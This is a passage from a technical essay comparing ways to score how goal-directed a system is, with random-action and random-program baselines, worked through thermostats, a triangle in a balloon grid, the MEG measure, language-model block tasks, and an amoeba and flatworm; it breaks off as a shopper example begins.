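The program net score of −13 comes from comparing 7 bits with 20. Changing the programming language can alter these numbers by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, but that translator can easily be longer than 20 bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that it can be arbitrarily long, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Kolmogorov already knew about this problem, which, according to *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013), is particularly bad for strings shorter than the universal machine itself, which typically has a length in the hundreds to thousands.

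Changing the language changes the net score by at most 2c bits, where c is the length of the translator between the two languages, or of the longer translator if the two directions differ. A random program in the new language has a probability of at least 2^(−c) of beginning with a translator for the old one, so every set of policies keeps at least that fraction of its probability. The score therefore changes by at most c bits, and K(U) also changes by at most c. If c is in the hundreds, we can conclude very little from a net score of −13.

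Suppose a language designed for giving instructions to appliances can express "keep the room at the set temperature" in 4 bits, but needs 25 bits for a rule that acts on the current temperature reading. If no shorter program does as well, the thermostat's net score in this language is +21. This condition is hard to meet, because the language must state goals briefly yet contain no short routine that works out what to do from a stated goal. Otherwise, a random program could combine that routine with the 4-bit goal and do as well in fewer than 25 bits.

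*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to Orseau and colleagues' definition of agency, which it describes in terms of compression. If a system makes only a single two-way choice, for example, its policy already has a very short description, so there is nothing left to compress.

Some other measures depend on the language even more. Legg–Hutter intelligence averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this measure is entirely subjective because it depends on the universal machine. The 2c bound at least gives net scores some protection, since a net score above 2c stays positive in both languages. But a simple thermostat's program score never grows that large.

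Under the uniform action baseline, the language affects only K(U), by at most c bits, and a long enough run outweighs any fixed change. The uniform score also depends on how we divide behaviour into actions. If we record the heater every six seconds instead of every minute, the perfect thermostat's score rises from 100 to 1,000 bits, although the heater does the same thing. Splitting one action into several also changes the score. Suppose "on" becomes seven power settings, all of which count as right when the room is cold, and half of the readings are cold. A random action is then right with probability 7/8 after a cold reading and 1/8 after a hot one, and the perfect thermostat scores 160 bits.

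The form of the table matters too. If policies may depend only on the current reading, the table has two rows and the perfect thermostat scores 2 bits. The program baseline includes this small table, encoded in 5 bits, so repeating the same rule hardly changes the program score.

### What the thermostat would do with a different heater

The scores so far depend only on what the thermostat does with an ordinary heater. Kenton and colleagues instead propose a causal test, in which a system is an agent if its policy would have been different had its actions had different effects. In their example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe fails the test. It stops the water about as well as anything could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

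The test uses a causal model in which each variable has a mechanism, the way it responds to its causes. For a thermostat, the variables could be the heater switch, the room temperature and the occupants' comfort. The mechanism of the switch is the thermostat's rule. An experimenter changes another mechanism, such as how the heater affects the room, while holding the rest fixed, and checks whether the rule changes. The experimenter then repeats the change with the switch disconnected from everything it affects. If the rule changed the first time but not the second, it depends on the switch's effects, and the switch represents an agent's decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

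They apply the idea to a heater that has been altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reason the same way about reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't.

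A score can also detect this difference if the assumed environment includes altered heaters. In an example derived here, half of all heaters are reversed, and a light shows after each step whether the action was right. An ordinary thermostat ignores the light, so it is right 100 times with a normal heater and never with a reversed one. It averages 50, which about 53 per cent of random tables equal or exceed, so its uniform score is 0.9 bits. An adaptive thermostat that reverses its rule after a mistake gets at most one step wrong with either heater. To match it, a random table must have the right action at 99 later steps with each kind of heater, so the adaptive thermostat scores 198 bits.

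The adaptive thermostat still scores low under the program baseline. If its program takes 15 bits, its net score on a 20-bit goal is at most −5, although it passes the causal test on its own. A well-tuned PID controller with fixed gains can have a positive program net score, yet it fails the causal test. Adapting to changed consequences is therefore a different property from being hard to produce with a random program.

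The causal test also depends on a choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, we must choose its boundary, which causal variables to use, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless some further principle rules such goals out. The net score is one such principle, and it requires a choice of baseline and language. Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. This objection seems too strong for net scores, since the result is a matter of fact once we have made these choices.

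### Intuitions for and against the thermostat

A working thermostat, unlike a broken one, reliably does what it is for. People who know nothing about its wiring can use its goal to predict what it will do. These are good reasons to prefer the uniform verdict, and people also commonly call a thermostat a very simple agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives it as a standard example of an agent that follows simple rules, which it ranks below agents that compare possible outcomes.

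Kagan and colleagues observe that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent. They propose that a system can have agency only if its own activity changes how it processes information. An ordinary thermostat merely reacts, so it does not qualify. This agrees with the result of scoring the simple thermostat against random programs, but for a different reason, because description length does not depend on whether a rule changes. People who think a thermostat's purpose belongs to its designers will find the causal test more natural.

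*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, gives a reason closer to the program baseline. Bennett argues that an animal seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and that no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. The goal of getting food unifies them. A thermostat's behavior doesn't need a goal to unify it, because one simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does.

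Dennett imagines additions to a thermostat that would change this. It gets an eye to recognize shivering occupants and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and it buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the program longer, while the goal of keeping the occupants warm stays about the same. If the improved device needed thirty separate rules of 7 bits each, and no shorter program did as well, it would score about 210 bits against the program baseline and have a net score of about +190 on a 20-bit goal. The condition that no shorter program does as well is strong, because a single program that worked out all thirty rules from the goal could remove most of that score.

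## A triangle moving among balloons

The thermostat's program scores depend on description lengths that someone had to stipulate. Orseau and colleagues, who placed the thermostat on the border between agents and devices, also ran an experiment in which both sides of the comparison can be calculated. They defined a small class of goal-seekers and a small class of mechanical rules, and worked out how well each predicts the path of a yellow triangle on a computer grid.

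The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) have fixed positions on the grid. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so there is no hidden fact about whether it "really" wants a balloon. One can only compare how probable the moves are under each of the two classes.

### Goal-seekers and reflex rules

The first class, the "agents", consists of triangles that try to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, a planning algorithm finds the best moves from every cell. An agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, choosing evenly if several moves qualify. Since nobody knows ε, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. For a path of T steps, k of which are best moves, the average is

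Pr[path | balloon] = (product of 1/m over all steps) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T,k)]

If the triangle took one of the best moves available at that step, m is the number of best moves. Otherwise, m is the number of available moves that were not best. Each balloon gets a quarter of the weight.

The second class, the "devices", consists of reflex rules. A device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell ahead of it in that direction (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations, with 4^24 (about 280 trillion) ways to assign a fixed move to each. One such rule is to turn when facing a wall and otherwise keep going. Devices can also be noisy, with an unknown probability for each move in each situation, and the calculation averages over all values of these probabilities. As a result, the predicted probabilities adjust to the triangle's earlier moves.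 The first time a situation comes up, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle turns left, the probability of a left turn in the same situation rises to 2/5 the second time, and to 1/2 the third time if it turns left again.

Both classes start with a prior probability of one half, so by Bayes' theorem the final odds equal the ratio of the two likelihoods.

In theory, Orseau and colleagues propose a much larger class of devices, containing every computable rule with a weight of 2^(−length). This is close to the program baseline. The class includes programs that take a goal and compute the actions, so a device can imitate any agent by including an interpreter of fixed length, and the agents' lead can never exceed a limit set by that length. They also suggest penalizing running time, which weakens this limit. The experiment uses only the reflex rules, which cannot plan a route.

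### The costs, with coin flips added

Orseau and colleagues report each result as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower value means a better prediction, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the value under the uniform action baseline, which is the number of steps times ln 4.

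| Path | Steps | Device | Agent | Uniform actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | not stated | 18.16 | 11.31 | at least 26.34 (see below) |
| Slowly to the blue balloon | 66 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.50 |
| Following walls | not stated | 20.09 | 45.55 | unknown |
| Random moves | 100 | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.63 |

The verdicts between agent and device are mostly as expected. Circling and wall-following look mechanical, while the two trips to a balloon look purposeful. The agent explanation's lead on the direct path is fairly small, at 6.85 nats or odds of about 940 to 1, because a reflex rule also predicts a triangle that mostly keeps going the same way well. The blue balloon is harder to reach. The triangle took 30 more steps than the shortest route, which takes 36, and on a grid that means between 15 and 30 wrong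 moves. It still looks like an agent because reflex rules predict the winding route even worse than the agent explanation does.

Two of the published tables contain inconsistencies. For wall-following, the two scores differ by 45.55 − 20.09 = 25.46 nats, so with equal priors the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior should also be 25.46. The table gives 17.24, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The conclusion against the agent explanation holds whichever number is wrong, since even 17.24 nats gives that explanation a probability of about 3 in 100 million.

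The circling table has a smaller error. It gives the device cost as 18.01, but its posterior implies 37.48 − 19.40 = 18.08. The device formula also gives 18.08 if the triangle circles a block of four cells, which puts it in one situation seven times and in three others six times each. The calculations below use 18.08.

The number of steps in the direct path can be estimated from its 11.31 nats under the agent model. If the other three balloons are ignored, this fits a 19-step path with two equally good moves at ten of the steps. Uniform random actions would take 26.34 nats over 19 steps. A 39-step path with nine such ties fits equally well and would raise the uniform figure to 54.07 nats.

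### What reflex rules take away

On the slow path to the blue balloon, the agent explanation scores about 19.5 nats higher than uniform actions, but only 11.5 higher than reflex rules. The 8-nat difference comes from regularities that a reflex rule can capture, such as continuing down a corridor.

Xu and Rivera propose splitting a comparison in this way, using a chain of intermediate baselines, comparing each with the next, and multiplying the ratios. They call uniformly drawn policies a very poor baseline for highly coherent ones, because a classifier may separate the two so easily that its outputs pile up near 0 and 1. For the blue path, the chain runs from coin flips to reflex rules to goals, and the two steps add up to 8.0 + 11.5 = 19.5 nats. They also consider the device mixture more elegant than their uniform draw, which they describe as a rough approximation to it.

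Random moves show what happens without a third option. Orseau and colleagues report a probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving triangle is a device. However, the uniform baseline predicts these moves better than either class. If all three explanations had equal priors, coin flips would get about 95 per cent, reflex rules about 5 per cent and goals less than half of one per cent. (The published counts for this path add up to 99 moves, which would lower the uniform cost to 137.24 and strengthen the result slightly.)

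Neither class does much worse than coin flips here, because each can imitate them. A device can give all four moves the same probability in every situation. An agent does the same when ε is 3/4 if each step has one best move, or when ε is 1/2 if each step has two. The best-fitting ε for the random path was about 0.6, so the "agent" in this explanation takes the wrong move most of the time.

The reflex class is therefore a small, computable version of the program baseline. It includes coin flips as a special case and can describe some simple regularities, but it misses patterns that a class of all programs would capture. For example, if a triangle in the open repeatedly moved right three times and then up three times, no reflex rule could fully predict its moves, because a device remembers only one move. A goal might then score better only because the reflex class can't describe a simple routine.

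### If going in circles were a goal

Under uniform actions, the circling triangle does not look like an agent, because the goal explanation takes 37.48 nats and coin flips take only 34.66. The same baseline gave a large net score to the machine that is always off. The results differ because the list of goals included one tailor-made for the machine but allows the triangle only balloons, so the triangle's result should not be credited to the baseline.

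Suppose we add a fifth goal, "go in circles", which rewards the triangle for turning in the same direction at every step. The planning algorithm must then keep track of the last move as well as the position. There is always exactly one best move, and the triangle takes it all 25 times. With five equally weighted goals, the path has a probability of at least 1/5 × 1/26 under the agent class, so in this calculation its negative log probability falls from 37.48 nats to ln 130, or 4.87 nats. This is almost 30 nats lower than under coin flips.

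The new goal also beats the reflex rules, by about 13 nats. This is partly because we added it after seeing the path and charged only one fifth of the prior for it. A fairer comparison would add a tailor-made goal for every one of the 4^24 fixed reflex rules. Only four situations occur on the circling path, so one in 4⁴ of these goals fits all the moves, and the cost is

ln(4⁴ × 26) = 8.80 nats

This is still far below the 18.08 nats of the device class, but only because a tailor-made agent has one error rate for the whole path, whereas a device has to learn its probabilities separately in each situation. The remaining difference has nothing to do with goals. If the devices were fixed rules with a single unknown error rate, they would also need 8.80 nats for the circling path. The two explanations would then be tied, for the same reason that a tailor-made goal gains nothing under the program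 baseline. The goal would still lead coin flips by 26 nats.

The choice of goals also determines the result for another of the paths, in which the triangle first heads for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent explanation needs 92.14 nats to describe the path, and the device explanation is better at 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so that switches become rarer over time. The agent explanation then needs only 30.30 nats, which is 34 fewer than the device explanation. This extension is reasonable because people do change their minds, but a class that allowed frequent switches between many goals could fit almost any path and would need a penalty to match that flexibility.

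Other researchers doubt that the two explanations should compete. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with beliefs and a goal, without asking whether the goal improves predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its environment.) Simon McGregor, who worked on the balloon experiment, later took a similar view. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. It shows that, in its framework, every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial.

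If they are right, it is odd to say that the randomly moving triangle has a 92 per cent probability of being a device. The likelihoods are unaffected, because they only measure how well two sets of assumptions predict the moves. By contrast, a mere consistency check would not distinguish the circling triangle from the one that goes straight to a balloon if the circling one may have a trivial goal.

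*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The circling path gives this some support, since adding one goal lowered the agent cost by more than 32 nats. In this experiment, though, it is easy to trace how the result depends on the class, because each class is written down in full and anyone can recalculate with a different one.

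### Likelihood ratios and tail probabilities

The balloon comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which requires a goal, a baseline, and a model of how an agent with that goal behaves, including its mistakes. We divide the probability of the exact observed moves under that model by their probability under the baseline. The tail-based score g needs only the goal and the baseline.

For example, the slow path to the blue balloon scores 91.50 nats against uniformly random actions, which is the score for matching all 66 moves. The score for "reach the blue balloon within 66 steps" would be smaller, because many other paths also get there in time. Calculating it would require the layout of the walls.

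Both numbers are easy to calculate for the thermostat with 100 readings. The last column of this table applies the agent formula above to the goal of switching the heater correctly and compares the result with uniform actions.

| Right actions out of 100 | Score g, bits | Log likelihood ratio, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| 90 | 55.9 | 49.4 |
| 50 | 0.9 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 49.4 |

In the first two rows, the likelihood ratio is about 6.5 bits lower than the score. Because the agent's error rate is unknown, the model gives the same probability to each of the 101 possible numbers of right actions, from 0 to 100, which lowers the ratio by log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. In the third row, the ratio is negative because coin flips predict 50 right actions better than the agent model does. The score can never be negative, so it cannot count as evidence against a goal in this way.

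The last row exposes a flaw in the agent model. A thermostat that is wrong 90 times out of 100 gets the same likelihood ratio as one that is right 90 times, because the model's prior makes an error rate of 0.9 just as likely as one of 0.1. Similarly, if there were always one best move on the grid towards the blue balloon and the triangle avoided that move 100 times in a row, the agent class would beat coin flips by at least 22 nats, and the triangle would seem to want the balloon. A prior that favours small values of ε would fix this, and the general formula of Orseau and colleagues allows one, but the experiment uses a flat prior. A tail score doesn't have this problem, since almost every random policy does at least as well as the thermostat that is wrong 90 times.

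Statisticians call the two kinds of number p-values and Bayes factors. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) describes how a p-value exaggerates the evidence compared with a Bayes factor, and how to inflate the p-value to remove the exaggeration. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as any nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio against a single null hypothesis is an e-value, and 1 divided by an e-value is a valid p-value. But 1 divided by a p-value is not generally an e-value, as the average of 2^g showed earlier.

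The ratio has an advantage over a tail probability when the experimenter decides how long the path should be. Even if the experimenter checks the ratio after every move and stops when it looks most impressive, the probability that coin flips would ever bring it to c is at most 1/c, by an inequality that Shafer and colleagues credit to Jean Ville. For the blue path, the ratio of goal to coin flips is about 280 million, so the probability that coin flips would ever produce a ratio that large is at most 1 in 280 million. Recalculating a tail probability after each move and keeping the smallest one gives no such guarantee.

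The guarantee is weaker against reflex rules. The device mixture counts as a single null hypothesis, so the ratio of 940 on the direct path limits false alarms to 1 in 940 for a device drawn at random from that mixture, but not for every particular device. An engineer who knew the maze might find a reflex rule that led straight to the magenta balloon, and the triangle would then look like an agent every time it ran. Similarly, a high score against the program baseline makes a randomly written program an unlikely source of the behaviour but cannot exclude a program that somebody wrote to produce it.

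## A mouse seeking cheese and an amoeba following a chemical trail

In the balloon experiment, a goal-seeker was as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead assume that an agent makes worse mistakes less often. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

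The main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on and then moves left or right. The candidate utility function U gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

### The most random way to do well

To predict behaviour from a goal, MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected utility that some policy could reach, and for each one take the most random policy that reaches it. (Policies here may give probabilities for actions.) "Most random" means having the highest entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. The idea is to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For the mouse, these policies all have the form

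Pr[towards the cheese] = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, a large β takes it to the cheese almost every time, and a negative β makes it avoid the cheese. MEG uses the β that predicts the actual behaviour best and compares its predictions with uniformly random ones:

MEG = average of [ln(probability under the best β) − ln(1/A)], summed over all decisions

where A is the number of available actions. For the 80 per cent mouse, the best β is ln 2, which predicts the cheese side with probability 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform prediction, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that is always right gets 0.69.

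MEG is a likelihood ratio, so its baseline can be a single uniformly random policy. By our calculation, 80 right out of 100 trials gives an MEG of 27.8 bits, close to the tail-based score of 30.7 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same if we add a constant to U or multiply it by any number except zero. This would not hold if β were fixed at 1, because the always-right mouse's moves would then have a log probability of −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, although U and 2U express the same preferences. U can even be multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 for the goal of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and they suggest putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random ones.

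They also prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln A over all decisions. A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only best policy for U, or the only worst one. The uniform score has the same upper bound.

If the mouse cannot affect U, MEG is zero. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that in a maze without cheese, random wandering is then indistinguishable from a search for cheese, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. I think zero is the right answer for a measure of evidence, and g is also zero, since every policy does equally well. The essay also raises the harder problem of whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. With one piece of cheese in the maze, these goals predict the same moves. Subtracting K(U) would select the goal that is simplest to describe, which may not be the mouse's.

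### A hundred trials with the same rule

The mouse that always chooses correctly gains 0.69 nats in each independent trial, so its MEG is 69 nats after 100 trials and 693 after 1,000, although its rule still has only two entries.

For a program baseline, we can replace the uniform prediction with the mixture of all computable rules that Orseau and colleagues propose in theory. If the mouse's rule takes 7 bits, like the thermostat's, its lead over this mixture can never exceed 7 bits, or 4.9 nats. Under the uniform baseline, its lead passes 4.9 nats on the eighth trial.

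The 80 per cent mouse's lead over the mixture is also limited, even though listing its mistakes would take many bits, because the mixture includes rules that give probabilities. Suppose the rule "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8" takes 10 bits. The lead over the mixture then can't exceed 10 bits, whereas the lead over the uniform baseline reaches 10 bits after about 36 trials.

### CliffWorld

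MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal square is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG for this reward and searched for the utility function with the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent functions of the agent's position.

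In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but moved at random some of the time. With 10 per cent random moves, MEG was 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. With 50 per cent, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 70 per cent or more both were close to zero.

The true-reward figure of 10 per cent is already very low compared with the 37.8 that a fully optimal policy scored in the second experiment, when the goal was a single square. The model of mistakes is probably the reason, because some random moves lead off the cliff. An agent with a high β would almost never make such a move, so only a low β can fit the behaviour. With a single error rate for all mistakes, as in the balloon experiment, the agent would keep roughly three quarters of its lead over random moves (assuming four moves per square, one of them best).

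The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four, with an optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward, nats | MEG for the best function found, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall in the middle column to the growing number of policies that do well, which makes success weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. In the last step, however, the value rises from 16.8 to 18.9. In the first row, the search found a function that scores lower than the true reward, which can happen because the search only guarantees a lower bound.

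The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fits its behaviour better than the true one. With four goal squares, the narrower goal scores 16.5 nats higher, or about 24 bits. Naming one square out of 40 takes only 5.3 bits, so against uniform random actions the narrower goal would probably still score higher if we subtracted K(U). Against a program baseline, neither goal could score more than the length of a program for the route.

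MEG doesn't penalize complex goals. To avoid tailor-made goals, it doesn't let the utility function U depend on the system's own actions. If U could depend on them, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues expect to learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. But excluding actions doesn't help with the machine that always outputs "off". If the machine controls a lamp, a utility function that rewards darkness depends only on the lamp, and the machine still gets the full 69 nats over 100 steps.

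### A poor nose or a small appetite

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may be unable to smell it reliably, or may not care much about it. MEG is 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two possibilities by dividing by what the system could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

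Here R is the system's average return, R₀ is the return of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, and R_c is the best return possible with the system's capabilities. The mouse's average return is 0.6 and a random mouse's is 0. If the mouse's nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, R_c is also 0.6 and the mouse is fully goal-directed. If its nose is perfect, R_c is 1 and its goal-directedness is 0.6.

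Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models from spring 2025 tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but could only measure the blocks' heights with some error. They estimated R_c by testing how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then built the tower without doing so.

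For R₀, the simulation picks two blocks at random rather than generating random text, which would hardly ever contain a valid command. An example calculated for this report shows why R₀ matters. With three blocks of between 5 and 10 cm, two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 16.25 cm. A model that averages 16 cm reaches 98 per cent of the best height, but its goal-directedness is only 0.8 if it could have measured the blocks perfectly.

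Using random programs as the baseline would change this measure very little. The blocks' heights can't be inferred from their names, so a program that builds a tower without measuring also averages 15 cm. Unless many random programs measured the blocks and chose the tallest, R₀ would stay close to 15 cm. Everitt and colleagues use only the average return of the random policy, whereas g depends on how rare good policies are.

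Two papers also subtract a random agent's return, but they do so to measure performance rather than goal-directedness. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) scores a uniformly random policy as 0 and the optimal policy as 1. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) scores random play as 0 and human play as 1 on Atari games.

Researchers don't always include a random agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's moves in a grid with optimal ones, and also try to decode its plans from its internal activity. When they placed a useless key in the grid, 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves went towards it, and they conclude that the key distracted the model. A random agent would have helped judge the size of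 the effect, since two of the four possible directions usually lead closer to any given square.

### An amoeba and a flatworm

In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed a measure of intelligence for all organisms, including those without brains:

search efficiency = log₁₀(average cost of a random walk / average cost for the organism)

The random walk must have the same constraints and costs as the organism. A value of 2 means that the organism reaches its goal at a hundredth of the random walk's cost.

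Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. The food is 100 micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. They estimate how long a random walk would take by dividing the squared distance by a measured motility of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They use 100 seconds for the real cell, so the ratio of the two times is 150 to 200, which gives a search efficiency of 2.18 to 2.30.

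The 100 seconds look too short. According to the same paper, the cell extends a pseudopod (a temporary bulge that pulls it along) of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, and at that rate it would need about 500 seconds. The search efficiency then falls to between 1.5 and 1.6. The random-walk formula is also approximate, and Chis-Ciure and Levin note that a common alternative halves the time. Both versions estimate how long the cell takes to drift 100 micrometres in any direction. Finding one particular patch would take longer, and the time would depend on the size of the area.

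Their second example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, in water containing barium chloride. The barium destroys the worm's head within three days, but by day 37 the worm has grown a new head that tolerates barium. About 2,700 genes have different activity levels in the new head than in the old one. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume the worm has to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of 5.6 × 10^27 possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, a blind search would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worm takes 3.2 million seconds, so its search efficiency is about 21.

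They call this estimate conservative, but it depends mostly on the assumed number of genes. The same method gives 8.6 for five genes and 44 for twenty. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, the search efficiency would fall from 21 to 15.

### How short is the amoeba's rule?

Biologists have modelled the amoeba's steering with simple rules. Neilson, Veltman and colleagues (2011), in *Chemotaxis*, simulated a cell without an internal compass. Its pseudopods split at random, and those at higher concentrations of the chemical tended to survive. The simulated cells moved much like real ones, and doubling or halving most parameters made little difference. Alonso, Kirkegaard and Endres (2025), in *Persistent pseudopod splitting is an effective chemotaxis strategy in shallow gradients*, used a six-parameter model in which pseudopods in twelve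 directions compete for a limited supply of the protein actin. In *Memoryless chemotaxis with discrete cues*, a cell without memory searches for the source using only local information.

For illustration, we assume that "follow the pseudopod with the highest concentration" takes 20 bits. The amoeba's score under the program baseline is then at most 20 bits. If the six parameters of Alonso and colleagues also count, and each has to be right to within a factor of two over a 10,000-fold range, they add about 22 bits and raise the limit to about 42.

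We can estimate the uniform score by treating the random walk as diffusion along a line and calculating the probability that it covers the distance in the time the cell takes, which is 500 seconds per 100 micrometres.

| Distance | Search efficiency, converted to bits | Score, random walk | Score, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 micrometres | about 5 | 13 to 17 | at most 20 to 42 |
| 1 millimetre | 8 to 9 | 112 to 148 | at most 20 to 42 |

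Over the shorter distance, the two baselines may give similar scores. Over a millimetre, the random-walk baseline gives a far higher score, although the cell uses the same rule. Search efficiency grows much more slowly because it compares average times, and a random walk eventually reaches the target.

We can't put random programs directly into the formula for search efficiency. Some programs never move the cell, so the average cost would be infinite, and so would every organism's search efficiency. The tail probability avoids this because a program that never arrives counts as a failure.

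Dembski, Ewert and Marks argued for intelligent design by comparing evolution with a blind search. *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) responded that a process that moves to fitter neighbouring genotypes does far better than blind search, and so belongs to a tiny fraction of all possible searches. A search can therefore be rare without having an ingenious mechanism. The same may be true of the flatworm. If its cells adjust their genes by a short feedback rule, the program baseline would give it a much lower score than the 70 bits that correspond to a search efficiency of 21.

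### The case for random actions

Goal-directedness is much easier to calculate against random actions than against random programs. With random programs, nobody can calculate K exactly, even for the mouse. With random actions, MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, and their method reliably finds the best β for a known utility function. The method may still be impractical for large environments, and it requires being able to try out policies in the environment.

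Scoring against random actions also doesn't require choosing a programming language, which matters most for simple systems such as the thermostat. Someone still has to choose a list of actions, such as picking a block or extending a pseudopod, but others can inspect and vary that choice. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that chance is neutral between kinds of organism, whereas a comparison with human or animal problem-solving would favour organisms with brains from the start. They concede that their measure is only as good as the random walk it uses.

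I find another argument more convincing. Comparing a system with random actions measures its effect rather than its ingenuity. An amoeba that reaches food 30 times sooner than it would by chance has the same advantage whether its rule takes 20 bits or 20,000. Someone who wants to know how strongly a system steers events towards an outcome may not care how hard its program is to find. Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure also adds up over independent stages of a task, as a measure of effect should. A score against random programs need not, because a program that reuses one rule at every stage has to be drawn only once.

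This argument works best when the goal is fixed beforehand, as food is for the amoeba, because random actions otherwise reward tailor-made goals.

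## A shopper who picks red things

The amoeba's goal was fixed beforehand. Under PreDCA, a proposal by Kosoy, an AI has to infer its user's goal from behaviour and then act on it, so the choice of baseline can change which goal scores highest.

A summary of PreDCA uses a shopper called Alice to illustrate the problem. Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, in that order. The goal "take an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her picks perfectly but is long. "Take red things" is shorter and seems more natural.

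### Three goals for four picks

Suppose the basket holds 16 items, four of them red, and Alice picks four items without putting any back. Her picks happen to be in alphabetical order, which suggests a third goal, "take red things in alphabetical order". A goal counts as achieved only if all four picks fit it.

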